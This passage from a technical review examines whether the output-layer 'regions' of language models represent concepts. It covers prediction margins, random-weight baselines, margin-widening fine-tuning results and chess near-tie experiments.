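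The opposite problem arises when one token has several meanings. Both senses of " bank", for example, share one region. Ma and Wolfinger mention a similar case, in which " dog" is the start of "dogma", and accept it as a limitation of using tokens to represent concepts.

The hidden states that occur in practice may provide a partial answer. Mabrok, who also calls the regions "concept regions", estimated that the final hidden states of six small models lie near curved surfaces of only about 11 to 17 dimensions, although the states themselves have between 768 and 2,048. A region is a single piece, but it can meet a curved surface in several separate patches, so the two meanings of " bank" could occupy different patches of the same region. The patches, rather than the region, would then represent the meanings, which is closer to the older idea that concepts are clusters.

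A hidden state's region also depends on what is likely to come next in the text, which may differ from what the text is about. After "My dog likes to", the hidden state might lie in the region of " play", even if it also contains information about the dog. After the last word of many sentences about complicated subjects, the most likely next token is a full stop, so the region theory would label the hidden states there with the same concept.

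### Random weights

The power-diagram theorem also applies to an untrained output layer filled with random numbers. In thousands of dimensions, nearly every token in such a layer has a region, so the existence of the regions is no evidence that they represent concepts.

A rival theory has faced a similar objection. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues showed in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that random data can produce results like those other researchers had presented as evidence for a geometry of concepts. Ma and Wolfinger cite this work and included random baselines in their experiments partly for this reason.

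Knowing which regions border each other doesn't help much either. Zucchet and colleagues' results on random vectors imply that, with enough dimensions, any two tokens can very probably tie for the highest score. Almost every region then borders every other, whether or not their tokens have related meanings.

The best reply is that training determines which texts lead to which regions. A trained network sends many different descriptions of dogs to the region of " dog", and an untrained network doesn't. The regions are therefore meaningful in a modest sense, because each one collects the contexts in which the model gives a certain token the highest probability. But on this account the meaning belongs to the whole network, and the same regions would mean something else with a different network underneath.

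One advantage of the regions is that they have exact borders, whereas a researcher usually has to choose a threshold for a direction or a cluster. When a hidden state crosses the border of the " dog" region, the greedy prediction changes. The regions therefore describe the model's output precisely, even where they don't identify a concept.

### What distance to a border predicts

A hidden state's margin is the gap between its two highest logits. Because it is a difference between logits, it doesn't change when we add the same vector to every unembedding vector, unlike the domination score. The margin also determines the ratio of the top two tokens' probabilities. With a margin of 0.5, the top token is about 1.65 times as probable as the runner-up, so its probability can't exceed about 0.62.

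Mabrok measured margins on Wikipedia text in GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models. Between 40 and 51 per cent of the margins were below 0.5, and larger models generally had wider ones. Margins were only weakly related to entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary. The rank correlations were between −0.16 and −0.23.

Mabrok also proves that, under certain smoothness conditions, the share of hidden states with a margin below a small threshold grows in proportion to that threshold. The measurements fit this well. But the law holds mainly because hidden states are spread smoothly across the borders, so we would expect the same pattern from many classifiers whose regions have nothing to do with concepts.

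Brett (2026), in *Geometric Properties of the Voronoi Tessellation in Latent Semantic Manifolds*, repeated the measurements on Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a newer model with 2,560 dimensions and a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens. The sample contained 256,577 positions in Wikipedia text. The next table shows how often the top token was correct.

| Margin | Positions | Top token correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 77,000 | 21.6 |
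| 0.5 to 1 | 49,000 | 31.5 |
| 1 to 2 | 56,000 | 46.6 |
| 2 to 5 | 53,000 | 78.1 |
| Above 5 | 21,000 | 99.3 |

Margins therefore predict accuracy very well. We would expect this from any model with realistic probabilities, because the top token can have a high probability only when the margin is wide.

The correlation with entropy was also much stronger than in Mabrok's models, at −0.65. The two sets of measurements may not be fully comparable. Mabrok found that 95 per cent of margins in GPT-2 XL were below 1.76, while the figure for Brett's model was 6.15. Model size alone seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

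Numerical precision affects the measurements too. The Qwen model normally computes its logits in a 16-bit format, which produced only 223 different margins in the sample. When Brett recomputed the logits in 32 bits, there were 238,399. Very small margins therefore describe the layer's geometry better than the model's behaviour in normal use, where rounding can hide them.

The borders are also informative only near the end of the network. When Brett applied the output layer to vectors from layers 24 to 28 of 32, positions that the model eventually predicted correctly tended to have narrow margins, but they tended to have wide ones in the last two layers. A map of the final hidden states is therefore a poor guide to what earlier layers represent, at least when applied to them directly.

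### Moving hidden states away from borders

If narrow margins caused errors, widening them should improve predictions. Brett tested this by training the Qwen model for another 200 steps with an extra term that rewarded separation between the most likely tokens. One version of the term widened the margin directly. The other, based on Fisher information, made the five most likely tokens easier to distinguish. The weight in the table sets the strength of the extra term.

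| Extra term | Weight | Median margin | Errors corrected | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 1.03 | – | – |
| Fisher information | 0.6 | 1.32 | 16,327 | 5,356 |
| Direct margin | 0.3 | 1.57 | 16,680 | 7,910 |
| Direct margin | 1.0 | 1.93 | 16,719 | 39,108 |

The strongest version nearly doubled the median margin but introduced more than twice as many errors as it corrected. So although a wide margin is a sign of a good prediction in a normally trained model, forcing margins to widen doesn't make the predictions good.

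Brett suggests that about 16,300 errors lay close enough to a better region for a change in geometry to correct them. Ordinary training may be a simpler explanation for the corrections. Every run also trained the model to predict the next token, on the same text that Brett used to count the corrections, and Brett did no control run without the extra term. Brett points out that margins widened further as the extra term grew stronger, which ordinary training can't explain. But the number of corrections barely changed, as we would expect if most of them came from the ordinary training that all the runs shared.

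The corrections were also concentrated in tokens with little meaning. With the Fisher method at weight 0.6, punctuation, symbols and spaces accounted for 66 per cent of the net improvement, and content words for 16 per cent. Average scores on six separate benchmarks didn't change.

Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation*, use the regions to explain why further training on a narrow task often makes a model worse at other tasks. They propose that narrow training makes the directions for different features overlap more, and that the resulting interference pushes hidden states into the wrong regions. Their training method limits changes in the margins against all competing tokens. In tests on 14 tasks and three model families, it preserved general abilities better than existing methods but used about 1.3 times the computation of ordinary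 training.

The explanation's claim about borders is true by definition, because a greedy prediction can change only if the hidden state crosses a border or a border moves past it. Evidence could refute only the claim about overlapping features. The method needs only the logits, so it can work even if the regions aren't concepts.

### Near-ties in chess

The choice between two nearly tied tokens can greatly affect the rest of the text. In *A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling*, Modenbach (2026) asked two open models to find the best move in chess positions, replaced the most likely token with the runner-up at one point in the answer, and let the model continue with greedy decoding. Modenbach collected about 4,000 points where this changed the recommended move. In one example, replacing " position" with " step" near the start of the analysis changed the recommendation from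 a pawn move to a knight move.

Modenbach then looked for a link between these near-ties and the model's internal representation of the board. The method uses the hidden state and the vectors and probabilities of the two leading tokens to define a small rotation. It applies this rotation to a vector from an earlier layer, then compares the resulting change with directions that correspond to facts such as "my knight is on f3".

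In Qwen2.5-32B, the difference between the two continuations aligned more strongly with the directions for more valuable pieces, with a rank correlation of 0.90. In Mistral Small 3.1, it aligned less strongly with the directions for more valuable pieces, with a correlation of −0.90. These results are opposite, although Modenbach treats them as similar, and each is based on only five types of piece.

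The two main directions of change accounted for 53 per cent of the variation with the real rotations and about 35 per cent with random rotations of the same size, so the construction picks up something specific to the model. But the chess knowledge it finds is in directions within an earlier layer, and the regions of the output layer serve only to identify the two competing tokens.
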